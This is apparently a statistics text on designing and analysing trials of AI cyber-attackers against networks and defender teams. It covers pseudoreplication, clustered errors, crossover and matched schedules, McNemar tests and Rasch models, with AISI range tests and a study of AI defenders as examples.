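More runs on Zero Energy would not show how often GPT-6.2 Astra could break into other networks, because AISI would still have tested it on only one. Suppose the model can reliably break into some networks and not others, and an assessor wants to know what share it can break into. Zero Energy is one success in a sample of one, so the exact 95% interval for that share runs from 2.5% to 100%. Even this interval is valid only if the network was chosen at random, and AISI designed Zero Energy to be difficult.

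Agreement between runs can mislead when the runs share a setup error. Hurlbert warned about aquaria that share one heating or filtration system, because a single breakdown affects every tank. All the completed runs on Zero Energy began with the same unintended access, and the results would still be 12 out of 12 and 11 out of 11 if the models needed that access to get in. AISI plans to test two starting points on the next version of the range, one outside the network and one with a foothold. That would show how much the access mattered, which repeating the present setup could not do.

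There are two reasons to expect the models to succeed on other networks. First, both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. An attacker that can work out a new route is less likely to depend on one network's weakness. Second, Zero Energy follows many standard defensive practices, so a network that follows fewer of them should be easier to enter.

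Other tests give reasons for caution. The security company Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The model averaged 52% on tasks that tested evasion, a skill that matters more when people are defending. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on Irregular's individual network-attack tasks but never solved Zero Energy, so a model can score highly on one set of networks and fail completely on another.

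For experiments with only one unit per treatment, Hurlbert accepted "common sense, biological knowledge, and intuition" as ways to judge whether a treatment had worked, but he did not accept statistical tests. By that standard, AISI's runs support an informed judgment about other networks but not a confidence interval for them.

### Analysing several runs per team

An assessor with several teams can run the attacker repeatedly against each and still draw conclusions about teams in general, if the analysis accounts for which runs share a team. Suppose A attacks each of six teams four times on one network and wins 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0 of those runs, for a total of 12 wins in 24. Four methods give very different 95% intervals for A's success rate against teams like these on that network.

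| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Pool all 24 runs, exact interval | 29% to 71% |
| Clustered standard error, multiplied by 1.96 | 24% to 76% |
| One average per team | 13% to 87% |
| Wild bootstrap | 0% to 100% |

Pooling ignores the grouping. Hurlbert called this "sacrificial" pseudoreplication, because the analyst has information about how the teams differ and throws it away.

The simplest remedy is to reduce each team's runs to one average and analyse the six averages, here 100%, 75%, 50%, 50%, 25% and 0%. Their standard deviation is 0.354, and dividing by $\sqrt6$ gives a standard error of 0.144. With only six averages, the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval is 2.57 instead of 1.96. It comes from the $t$ distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from a few values. Hurlbert recommended this method over more elaborate ones because it detects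 effects just as well and leaves less room for mistakes. It assumes that the team averages roughly follow a bell curve, which is doubtful for rates that can be 0% or 100%.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends the same averaging for language-model tests. For example, the company Artificial Analysis ran a 30-question mathematics test ten times per model. If all ten runs gave identical results, the extra nine would add no evidence, but treating the 300 answers as independent would make the result look far more certain than it is.

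Clustered standard errors keep the individual results and adjust for the grouping. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought them from the social sciences to language-model testing. In large samples, the formula amounts to

$$\text{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2},$$

where $s_{i,c}$ is the result of run $i$ against team $c$, $\bar s$ is the overall average and $n$ is the total number of runs. The formula adds up the deviations within each team before squaring them, so runs that stray in the same direction reinforce one another. In the example, the six sums are 2, 1, 0, 0, −1 and −2. Their squares add up to 10, and the standard error is $\sqrt{10}/24$, or 0.132.

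On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. But DROP has 588 passages, and the method needs many clusters (groups of related results). With few clusters, it understates the uncertainty. It measures each team's deviation from an average that includes that team's own results, which makes the deviations too small. The multiplier of 1.96 also assumes a known standard error, but here it is estimated.

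For six teams of equal size whose averages follow a bell curve, a test at the nominal 5% level gives a false positive 13% of the time. With two clusters, such as the hypothetical trial's two networks, the rate is 40%. *GYROval* (2026) cites the economists Cameron and Miller (a different Miller) for a minimum of about 50 clusters, and gives a false-positive rate of 8% to 12% for 11 to 20 clusters. Few exercises have even 11 defender teams.

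The formula fails with a single team because the deviations from the team's own average cancel out. The clustered standard error is then zero, and the assessor's least informative design appears perfectly precise. Resampling doesn't help. The evalci software (Chandrahas, 2026) builds its intervals by resampling whole clusters, but with one team every resample contains the same runs.

Econometricians often use the wild bootstrap when they have few clusters. To test whether A's true rate is, say, 40%, the analyst subtracts 40% from each team's average to get that team's deviation, then tosses a coin for each team and reverses the sign of its deviation if the coin lands heads. Repeating the coin tosses many times shows how large the overall deviation tends to be when the true rate is 40% and teams scatter evenly around it. If the observed deviation is larger than nearly all the simulated ones,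 the analyst rejects 40%. The confidence interval contains every rate that the test does not reject.

Six teams allow only 64 patterns of signs, and reversing every sign gives a deviation of the same size, so the smallest possible $p$-value is 2/64, or 3.1%. At the 5% level, an analyst can therefore reject a rate only if it is lower than every team's average or higher than every team's average. The interval runs from the lowest average to the highest, which in this example is 0% to 100%. With five teams, the smallest $p$-value is 6.3%, so no result could be significant at the 5% level. The wild bootstrap avoids the false precision of clustered standard errors, but it doesn't solve the problem of having too few teams.

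All three remedies fail if A wins every run against every team, because the results don't vary and each interval has zero width. The assessor can instead use only the first run against each team, which gives independent yes/no results if the teams are a random sample. Six wins against six teams then give an exact lower confidence limit of 54% for A's win rate, however many reruns follow. Random-effects models estimate the differences between teams directly, but they also need several teams.

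### When reruns are the right evidence

Some claims are about only one network. A hospital that tests an AI attacker on a copy of its own network does not need a sample of hospitals. If every run starts from the same saved state, all the runs have the same chance of success, and the ordinary exact interval is correct. Hurlbert accepted the equivalent design in ecology, where an experimenter who wants to know whether oak and maple leaves rot at different rates in one plot can put all the bags of leaves in that plot.

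Critics have complained that reviewers apply pseudoreplication too freely. Schank and Koehnle, in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*, argued that it had become a highly influential doctrine with very little critical analysis. Hurlbert, replying to other critics twenty years after the original paper, pointed out that valid tests exist for certain experiments without replicated treatments. Whether an analysis involves pseudoreplication depends on the claim as well as the data, so an assessor can't avoid it just by following a rule about the number of runs.

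Pooling all the runs can also make an interval too wide. Zhou and colleagues compared the pooled interval for their 99 programming problems with the correct interval for each of two claims. The pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about those same 99. It was too wide in the second case because pooling treats lasting differences in difficulty between problems as chance variation.

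Reruns on one network can also support a claim that an ability exists. One criterion for OpenAI's "Critical" rating, the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework, is that a model, given only a high-level goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. Thesis9 reported that AISI considered its results on Zero Energy to support the rating. In principle, a single success on a suitable network could meet such a criterion, and the other eleven show that the success was not a fluke. More runs would not settle whether a network with no active defenders and a setup error was hardened enough.

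A defender team is harder to hold fixed than a network, because an assessor can restore a network to its saved state but the team remembers earlier matches. Suppose attacker A has an 80% chance of beating a team at their first meeting, and that chance falls by five percentage points with each rematch. By the twelfth match it is 25%, and the average over all twelve is about 53%. That average is too low for an unprepared team and too high for an experienced one. Running the twelve attacks at the same time would prevent the team from learning between them, but the team would then be defending against twelve intruders at once. Only the first match directly tests a claim about a team that has never faced the attacker.

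## Paired, matched and crossed match schedules

Assessors often want to compare two attackers, such as an AI system and its successor, so they must decide which teams each attacker will face. If both attackers face the same teams, differences in team skill cancel out. But every team then plays at least twice, and what people remember from their first match can affect how they play later ones.

### What pairing removes

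Write the result (1 or 0) of attacker A against team $j$ as

$$Y_{Aj}=\mu_A+t_j+g_{Aj}+e_{Aj}.$$

Here $\mu_A$ is A's average success rate, $t_j$ is how much easier or harder team $j$ is than average for any attacker, $g_{Aj}$ is the extra ease or difficulty that A in particular has with that team, and $e_{Aj}$ is the luck of the match. With the same notation for attacker B, the difference between the two results against team $j$ is

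$$Y_{Aj}-Y_{Bj}=(\mu_A-\mu_B)+(g_{Aj}-g_{Bj})+(e_{Aj}-e_{Bj}).$$

The team's general skill $t_j$ cancels, but the attacker-by-team interaction $g$ remains. For example, a team that quickly notices password guessing may stop A, which guesses passwords, but miss B, which exploits outdated software.

Let $\sigma_t^2$, $\sigma_g^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ be the variances of the three terms. If both attackers meet the same $n$ teams, the average difference has variance $2(\sigma_g^2+\sigma_e^2)/n$. If each attacker has its own $n$ teams, the variance is $2(\sigma_t^2+\sigma_g^2+\sigma_e^2)/n$. Miller derived the same reduction in variance for two language models that answer the same questions.

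On one network of the hypothetical trial, differences between teams contribute 0.06 to the variance of a result, and luck contributes 0.16. Suppose that 0.04 of the 0.06 is common to both attackers and 0.02 is interaction. With twelve matches to spend, the assessor has three options:

| Schedule | Teams needed | Standard error of the difference | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attackers meet the same six teams | 6 | 0.245 | ±63 points |
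| Each attacker meets its own six teams | 12 | 0.271 | ±60 points |
| Each attacker meets its own three teams twice | 6 | 0.306 | ±85 points |

The intervals use $t$ multipliers, which are larger when there are fewer values. Pairing gives only six differences, and the larger multiplier cancels its advantage over using twelve separate teams. If only six teams are available, however, pairing is much better than splitting the teams between the attackers.

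The gain from pairing depends on the correlation $r$ between the two results in a pair. *Geographic pair-matching in large-scale cluster randomized trials* gives the ratio of the unpaired variance to the paired variance as $1/(1-r)$. Here $r$ is 0.04/0.22, or 0.18, so pairing improves precision as much as playing about 22% more unpaired matches would. The correlation is low because most of the variation in results is luck.

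Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar pattern in tests of language models. When two models answer the same questions, the randomness in their answers usually adds more noise to the comparison than the choice of questions does, so averaging repeated answers makes the comparison much more precise. On a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

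### Order and memory

If the defender is software, the assessor can restore it and the network to the same saved state before each attacker's run. Randomizing the order of the attackers is still worthwhile, because the assessor's own tools and instructions may change during the trial. If either run in a pair is lost, the assessor can't use the other in the paired comparison.

With human teams, the usual schedule is a two-period crossover. The assessor randomly picks three of the six teams to meet A first and then B, and the other three meet B first. Let $\delta$ be the true difference between A and B. Suppose that any attacker's chance of success changes by $\pi$ in the second match, because the team has had practice. Suppose also that it changes by a further $\lambda_A$ if the team's first opponent was A, or by $\lambda_B$ if it was B. These last two terms are carry-over effects. The expected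 differences between A's result and B's are

$$\text{A first: }\ \delta-\pi-\lambda_A,\qquad \text{B first: }\ \delta+\pi+\lambda_B.$$

The average of the two groups is $\delta+(\lambda_B-\lambda_A)/2$. The practice effect and any carry-over common to both attackers cancel, but half of any difference in carry-over remains. If A is noisy and the defenders learn a lot from it, meeting A first might cut B's chance by 20 points, while meeting B first cuts A's by only 10. The average would then overstate A's advantage over B by five points.

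Medical researchers avoid crossovers when a treatment has lasting effects. McKenzie, Taljaard and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, give clinician training as an example of something crossovers cannot evaluate, and a live match is a form of training. They also note that a two-period crossover can't distinguish carry-over from a treatment effect that changes between periods.

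Li, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, warn that estimates are biased when researchers test for carry-over and use only the first matches if they detect it. They cite the statistician Stephen Senn's advice to use a crossover only when carry-over is likely to be minimal, and then to analyse it as if there were none.

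A week's gap between matches, like the gaps medical trials often leave between treatments, won't make defenders forget how an intruder got in. Assessors can limit the effect of that memory more by planting different weaknesses in the network for the second match and withholding all feedback until both matches are over. A company could also send different staff to the second match, which limits what individuals carry over but makes the two results less alike.

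If a team withdraws after one match, the analyst cannot calculate its difference between A and B. If this leaves two teams in one order and three in the other, the analyst should average the differences within each order and then average the two means, so that the practice effect still cancels.

### Matching teams on a pretest

Matching avoids carry-over because each team meets only one attacker. The assessor gives every team a short defensive exercise, pairs teams with similar scores, and tosses a coin within each pair to decide which team meets attacker A. *Allocation techniques for balance at baseline in cluster randomized trials* describes a medical trial that matched communities into six pairs by location and past clinic attendance for sexually transmitted disease, then randomly chose one community in each pair for the new programme.

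The way the assessor forms pairs affects how closely they match. Suppose four teams score 10, 20, 29 and 40. Greedy pairing, which joins the closest two first, puts 20 with 29 and leaves 10 with 40, for a total gap of 39 points. Optimal pairing, which minimises the total gap, puts 10 with 20 and 29 with 40, for a gap of 21. *Comment* (2009), a response to a paper on matched trials, found in simulations that optimal pairing can be substantially better than greedy pairing. It also advised considering every available group when forming pairs, rather than picking some at random first.

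Imai, King and Nall argued in *The Essential Role of Pair Matching in Cluster-Randomized Experiments* (2009) that experimenters should match whenever feasible. Martin and colleagues had warned in a widely cited 1993 article that matching can reduce power in small samples. Imai and colleagues replied that this warning relied on a calculation that assumed groups of equal size. In data from a Mexican health insurance programme, where group sizes varied, they reported large gains from matching with as few as three pairs.

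In a trial of live matches, though, every team usually plays the same number of matches, so the warning applies. Matching six teams into three pairs raises the $t$ multiplier to 4.30, from 2.78 for two unmatched groups of three. Matching then narrows the interval only if the correlation within pairs exceeds about 0.58. In the hypothetical trial, even a perfect pretest would give a correlation of only 0.18, so matching six teams would widen the interval. With twelve teams the threshold falls to 0.25, which is still above 0.18.

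If one team drops out, the assessor must decide whether to keep its partner's result, and textbooks disagree. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Analysis of Matched-Pair and Stratified Experiments*, worked out what each choice estimates. Keeping the partner gives the difference between the two groups' average results among teams that finished. Dropping it gives a more complicated quantity, at best an average weighted towards the kinds of team most likely to finish. They found little support for the claim that dropping pairs protects against bias. In one experiment they reanalysed, the two choices gave estimates that differed by 14% on average, although only 1.4% of the data were missing, compared with the 17% that would be missing if one team in six dropped out.

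### More than two attackers

A Latin square extends the crossover to several attackers. With four attackers and four teams, one such schedule is:

| | Match 1 | Match 2 | Match 3 | Match 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Team 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Team 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Team 4 | D | A | C | B |

The assessor randomly assigns teams to rows and attackers to letters. Every attacker meets every team once and appears once in each position, so differences in team skill and steady improvement with practice don't favour any attacker. This square is also balanced for first-order carry-over, which *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials* defines as every treatment immediately preceding every other treatment equally often. But if teams learn the most from playing A, A still gains an advantage, because it is the only attacker that never plays straight after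 A. The analyst can estimate carry-over and correct for it, though this makes the estimates less precise.

If team 4 withdraws, D never meets a fresh team and A never plays second. The comparison then depends on an estimate of how much practice helps. Squares also come in fixed sizes, so the hypothetical trial, with its four kinds of match (A or B on either network), would need four or eight teams to fill whole squares.

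A team may not be able to play four matches. In a balanced incomplete block design, each team faces only some of the attackers, and every pair of attackers has the same number of teams in common. Four attackers form six pairs (AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD), so six teams playing two matches each can cover every pair once. The assessor randomises which team gets which pair and which attacker it faces first. Each attacker plays three matches, so it can't go first and second equally often.

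Only one team meets both A and B, but the other teams help to compare them. The analyst can subtract B's advantage over C from A's advantage over C, and do the same through D. If one result has variance $\sigma^2$ after team skill is removed, the direct comparison has variance $2\sigma^2$ and each indirect one has variance $4\sigma^2$. Weighting them by one half, one quarter and one quarter gives

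$$\tfrac14(2\sigma^2)+\tfrac1{16}(4\sigma^2)+\tfrac1{16}(4\sigma^2)=\sigma^2.$$

Three teams that each met both A and B would give a variance of $\tfrac23\sigma^2$ from the same number of matches per attacker, so the incomplete schedule is two-thirds as efficient. It is also sensitive to dropouts. If the AB team drops out, A and B can be compared only indirectly, and the variance of that comparison doubles. The variance rises by 25% for comparisons of A or B with C or D and is unchanged for the comparison of C with D.

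### Testing the six-team trial

Suppose both attackers meet all six teams on both networks, with these results:

| Team | Network 1 | Network 2 | A's wins minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only A wins | only A wins | 2 |
| 2 | only A wins | both win | 1 |
| 3 | only A wins | neither wins | 1 |
| 4 | both win | only A wins | 1 |
| 5 | only A wins | neither wins | 1 |
| 6 | neither wins | both win | 0 |

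On the first network, A wins five matches and B wins one. McNemar's test uses only the teams that stopped one attacker and lost to the other, so it excludes teams 4 and 6, whose results don't show which attacker is better. If A and B were equally good, each split result would be equally likely to favour either, and the chance of all four favouring the same attacker would be $2\times(1/2)^4$, or 12.5%. This is the exact two-sided $p$-value. With one match per attacker per team, McNemar's exact test is the same as the sign test.

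Five splits in the same direction give a p-value of 6.3%, and six give 3.1%. An exact test on one network can therefore reach the 5% level only if one attacker beats all six teams and the other loses to all six. If A had an 80% chance of beating each team and B had a 20% chance, this would happen in only 7% of trials.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against ever using the exact version of the test because it is so conservative. They favour the mid-$p$ version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result in each tail. Its p-value is 6.3% for four splits in the same direction and 3.1% for five. Its false-positive rate stayed below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they examined, but none had fewer than ten pairs. For six independent pairs, direct calculation gives a maximum rate of 3.9%. The mid-$p$ test is therefore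 the better choice for this trial, and it would detect the difference in the 80% versus 20% case 27% of the time.

They also recommend the large-sample version if the false-positive rate may slightly exceed 5%. It gives a $p$-value of 4.6% for the first network, but with only six pairs its false-positive rate can reach 6.5%. The same four splits can give a $p$-value of 12.5%, 6.3% or 4.6% depending on the test, so the assessor should choose the test before the trial.

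The two networks together provide twelve pairs, including six splits that all favour A. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 3.1%. This test is reasonable for a claim about these six teams, but for a claim about similar teams, each team must count as one unit, because a team's particular weakness to A can show up on both networks. The results favour A for five teams and are tied for one, so the sign test across teams gives a p-value of 6.3%.

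A randomisation test uses the size of each team's difference as well as its sign, and it reverses signs in the same way as the wild bootstrap. The observed differences total 6, and 4 of the 64 sign patterns give a total at least as far from zero, so the p-value is again 6.3%. If the differences were instead 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 and −1, the p-value would be 22% for the sign test but 9% for the randomisation test, because the one team that favoured B did so by only 1.

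This kind of test is attractive because its probabilities can come from the random assignment alone, as Imai and colleagues explain. But the 64 patterns apply only if a separate coin toss decides each team's order. If the assessor instead puts exactly three teams in each order, only 20 assignments are possible, and the smallest two-sided $p$-value is 2/20, or 10%. An analyst who still reverses the signs in all 64 ways is assuming that order has no effect. With eight teams, four in each order, there are 70 possible assignments and the smallest $p$-value is 2.9%. Cochran's Q test extends McNemar's test to three or more attackers that all meet the same teams, and hierarchical models can handle incomplete schedules.

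### Dynamic Cyber Ranges

The same logic applies to comparing a network with and without defenders. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran one AI attacker, driven by Claude Opus 4.6, on the same networks with and without AI defenders. The defenders used either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own hardware.

Two of the networks came from MHBench, an open test platform, where the attacker had an hour to collect marked files called flags. The other two came from the company CYBER RANGES, where the measure was the number of machines the attacker fully controlled. In the table, each number is the result of one session:

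| Network and defence | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 flags, one machine defended | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| MHBench, 6 flags, all machines defended | 6 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| MHBench, 30 flags, one machine defended | 20 | 18, 20, 21 | 18, 20, 20 |
| MHBench, 30 flags, all machines defended | 20 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Enterprise network, 13 machines | 6, 11 | 6 | 11 |
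| Two-organisation network, 15 machines | 3, 8, 3, 16 | 0 | 0 |

Each MHBench network had one undefended result, which appears twice in the table. The count of 16 on the last network includes machines beyond the original 15.

Comparing results on the same network with and without a defender avoids crediting the defender for flags the attacker would have missed anyway. With a defender on a database server in the larger MHBench network, the attacker took 20 of 30 flags, and the paper reports a 33% success rate for the defender. But the attacker also took 20 flags with no defender, so the measured benefit was zero.

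Defending every machine had a large and consistent effect. The attacker took no flags in any of eight sessions, compared with 6 and 20 flags without defenders. But on the larger network, the defenders' firewall rules made every server unreachable, which the rules of the hypothetical trial forbid. The defenders could keep this attacker out, but the result doesn't show that they could protect a network in use.

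The evidence from the enterprise network is much weaker. The paper reports that the Opus 4.6 defender cut the number of captured machines from 11 to 6 and tripled the time the attacker needed. Both comparisons use the attacker's better result from two undefended sessions. In the other undefended session, the attacker also captured 6 machines, after some workstations crashed. A single defended session isn't enough to separate the defender's effect from variation that large.

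On the two-organisation network, the attacker captured no machines in either defended session, fewer than in any of the four undefended sessions. But one defender, alias2-mini, put its firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the attacker's failure in that session mainly to existing protections, such as strong passwords, but these had not stopped the attacker in the undefended sessions. The attacker can therefore fail by chance even when the defender does little. The Opus 4.6 result is more convincing because the logs show the defender detecting the attacker after 32 minutes and shutting it out 16 minutes later.

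The order of the sessions also matters. On the CYBER RANGES networks, the researchers always ran the undefended sessions first and used them to choose the attacker's configuration. They also tightened the agents' instructions as problems appeared, and gave the defender a 30-minute head start. Any of these could have changed the results. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) used a better procedure, drawing the attacker's strategy, the simulated users and the network layout at random before each session.

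The paired runs support the conclusion that these defenders sharply reduced this attacker's success on the two MHBench networks when they covered every machine. They can't show how often AI defenders would help on other networks, let alone how human defenders would do. Even if all four networks had clearly favoured the defence, an exact sign test would give a two-sided p-value of 12.5%. Getting below 5% would take at least six networks, each with a defended and an undefended run in random order. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call for statistical evaluation in place of single runs.

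## Hierarchical models that separate attacker and defender strength

Paired tests show whether A beats B, but they don't estimate how strong each team is, and they can't use a match if the other match in its pair is missing. A hierarchical model uses every match to estimate the effects of attackers, teams and networks together. It needs more assumptions than a paired test, and with only six teams, some of those assumptions largely determine the results.

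### Building the model

The model uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, a 75% chance 1.10 and a 90% chance 2.20. Adding 20 percentage points to a 90% chance would give an impossible probability, whereas log-odds can take any value.

The six-team results from the paired comparison, added up over both networks, provide an example:

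| Team | A's wins in 2 matches | B's wins in 2 matches | Team's losses in 4 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 3 | 12 |

The simplest model has one term, the overall level $\mu$. The attackers won 12 of 24 matches, so $\mu$ is 0. The next model adds a term for attacker strength. Attacker A won 75% of its matches and attacker B won 25%, so A's strength is +1.10 and B's is −1.10.

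Defender strength comes next, with a minus sign because a stronger team makes success less likely. Against a team of strength 1, A's chance falls from 75% to 52% and B's from 25% to 11%. A network term then allows for one network being easier to attack. The attackers won six of twelve matches on each network, so its estimate is 0. The last term is the attacker-by-team interaction from the paired comparison. The whole model is

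$$\ln\frac{p_{ijk}}{1-p_{ijk}}=\mu+\alpha_i-d_j+w_k+g_{ij},$$

where $p_{ijk}$ is the chance that attacker $i$ beats team $j$ on network $k$. Adding the same amount to every attacker and every team changes nothing, so the analyst sets the average attacker and the average team to 0.

### Fixed attackers and random teams

The analyst can treat the strengths as fixed or random effects. Fixed effects are separate unknown numbers, one for each attacker or team, with no assumed connection between them. Random effects are draws from a shared bell curve whose standard deviation the model also estimates.

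Attackers A and B are usually fixed effects, because the assessor wants to know about those two systems and not about attackers in general. A study of many attackers would treat them as random effects instead. Similarly, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) treated 54 AI models as random effects to estimate how reliably tests rank models of that kind.

Conclusions from a model with fixed team effects apply to the six teams that played, while random team effects extend them to the population that the bell curve describes. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues similarly distinguish accuracy on a given benchmark from wider claims in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), a random effect doesn't require a random sample, only that the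 researcher could have chosen other items. That justifies using random team effects, but the assessor still has to say which teams the six represent.

Random effects also allow some comparisons that fixed effects do not. Suppose attacker A meets only teams 1 to 3 and attacker B meets only teams 4 to 6. With fixed team effects, nobody can tell whether A is stronger than B or faced weaker teams. A model with random team effects can compare them because it assumes that both groups of teams come from the same population, which is reasonable if the assessor assigned the teams at random.

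Two networks are too few to estimate how much networks vary, so the analyst should usually treat them as fixed effects and limit the claim to those two.

Ignoring this limit is a common error in psychology, where experimenters show a sample of people a sample of words or faces. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) showed in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* that an analysis that accounts for only one of the two samples can be badly biased, and they recommended a model with crossed random effects for people and stimuli. Their later review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017), gives the example of a memory researcher who averages each person's score over a word list and compares the averages. The researcher's result applies to other people only when the words are the same.

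An assessor who averages each team's results over two networks does the same thing. With the variance components of the hypothetical trial, the 95% interval from six team averages misses A's true success rate across all teams and networks about 10% of the time. With sixty teams on the same two networks, it would miss 48% of the time, because the interval narrows while the uncertainty about networks stays the same. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, report that the error in brain imaging likewise grows with more participants and shrinks with more stimuli. Of 100 experiments they reviewed, 63 should have treated the stimuli as a sample, and they knew of no primary study that had modelled participants and stimuli as crossed random factors.

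### The Rasch model

With only attacker and defender terms, this is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for school tests. Pupils correspond to attackers and questions to defender teams. The probability that attacker $i$ beats team $j$ is

$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{\alpha_i-d_j}}{1+e^{\alpha_i-d_j}}.$$

Multiplying the probabilities of all the results gives the probability of the whole table:

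$$\frac{\exp\left(\sum_i\alpha_iR_i-\sum_jd_jC_j\right)}{\prod\left(1+e^{\alpha_i-d_j}\right)}.$$

Here $R_i$ is attacker $i$'s total wins, $C_j$ is team $j$'s total losses, and the product runs over every match played. The results enter this formula only through these totals, so knowing who beat whom adds no further information about the strengths. Statisticians call such totals sufficient.

Sufficiency allows the analyst to compare attackers without estimating the teams at all. Suppose a team played A and B once each and lost exactly one of the matches. The probability that it lost to A is

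$$\frac{e^{\alpha_A-d_j}}{e^{\alpha_A-d_j}+e^{\alpha_B-d_j}}=\frac{e^{\alpha_A}}{e^{\alpha_A}+e^{\alpha_B}}.$$

Conditional estimation takes each team's number of losses as given, so the team's strength cancels out of the likelihood. It then chooses the attacker strengths that make the observed split of those losses between attackers most likely.

In the six-team table, each team played each attacker twice. Let $\theta=e^{\alpha_A-\alpha_B}$, the odds that A beats a given team divided by the odds that B does. A team with two losses could have lost both to A (weight $\theta^2$), one to each attacker in any of four ways (weight $4\theta$), or both to B (weight 1). A team with one loss must have lost either to A or to B, and a team with three losses must have stopped either A once or B once. The probability of the observed splits is therefore

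$$\left(\frac{\theta}{1+\theta}\right)^4\times\frac{\theta^2}{\theta^2+4\theta+1}\times\frac{4\theta}{\theta^2+4\theta+1}.$$

The first factor covers teams 2 to 5, the second covers team 1 and the third covers team 6. The expression is largest at $\theta=9.5$, which is a gap of 2.25 in log-odds. If B has a 25% chance against some team, A's chance against that team is then 76%. The exact 95% interval for $\theta$ runs from 1.03 to about 470, so these 24 matches barely establish that A is stronger and leave the size of its advantage very uncertain.

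Estimating $\theta$ together with a fixed effect for each of the six teams would give $\theta=22$. Each team's effect is estimated from four matches, and fitting it to chance results exaggerates the gap between the attackers. The bias is worst with one match per attacker per team, where the estimate of $\theta$ is the square of the conditional estimate. Also, the estimated effect is infinite for any team that won or lost every match.

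### What the Rasch model rules out

Without an interaction term, A's log-odds of winning exceed B's by the same amount against every team, and the teams rank in the same order against both attackers. Suppose instead that A always beats teams 1 to 3 and never beats teams 4 to 6, while B does the opposite. Each attacker wins half its matches and each team loses half, so the Rasch model estimates a 50% chance of an attacker win in every match, even though every team always loses to one of the attackers and never to the other.

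Ignoring interaction also makes the comparison look more certain than it is. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2011) found that leaving out this kind of term can produce "catastrophically inflated" false-positive rates, and *The Importance of Random Slopes in Mixed Models for Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* found the same problem in Bayesian models. In the six-team table, the exact conditional test under the Rasch model gives a two-sided $p$-value of 4.5%, compared with 6.3% for the sign test, which allows for interaction by counting each team once.

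Estimating the interaction requires repeated matches, because if each attacker meets each team only once, the model cannot separate the interaction from luck. The six-team trial has two matches for each of its twelve pairings, but they take place on different networks, so the model would still have very little data for estimating the interaction.

AI tests with more repetition suggest that the interaction between system and task matters. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) used *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from AISI, to analyse four language models' results on the 165 tasks of GAIA, with about ten attempts per task. Most tasks had success rates of either 0% or 100%. A statistical model that added separate effects for AI system and task fitted the results less well than one that allowed each combination its own success rate. A similar pattern in live matches would mean that some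 attackers nearly always beat certain teams and nearly always lose to others.

### Partial pooling

Team 6 stopped both attackers on the first network, a raw record of 100%, but two matches are weak evidence of a perfect defence. If an average team stops A 25% of the time and B 75% of the time, it stops both 19% of the time. Among six average teams, there is then a 71% chance that at least one stops both.

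With random team effects, the model takes this into account. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of team strengths. After two stopped attacks, the relative plausibility of each strength $d$ is

$$e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)}\times\frac{1}{1+3e^{-d}}\times\frac{1}{1+\frac13e^{-d}}.$$

The first factor is the bell curve, which gives more weight to strengths near the average. The other two are the chances that a team of strength $d$ stops A and stops B, and they give more weight to strong teams. Averaging the team's chance of stopping the two attackers over this curve gives the pooled estimate.

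A standard deviation of $\sigma=1$ is about right for the hypothetical trial, because it gives an evenly matched attacker's success rate a variance of 0.043, close to the 0.04 that comes from differences between teams in the trial. With this value, team 6's estimated stop rate is 63%, much closer to the average of 50% than to its raw record. On the second network, team 6 lost both matches, which brings its estimate back to 50%. Teams 3 and 5, which each stopped three of four attacks, have estimates of 60% instead of 75%.

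The pull towards the average is stronger when teams differ less and weaker when a team has played more matches. The table gives the pooled stop rate for a team that won every match, half of them against each attacker:

| Standard deviation of team strengths | Won 2 of 2 | Won 4 of 4 | Won 12 of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54% | 58% | 68% |
| 1 | 63% | 70% | 83% |
| 2 | 77% | 85% | 93% |

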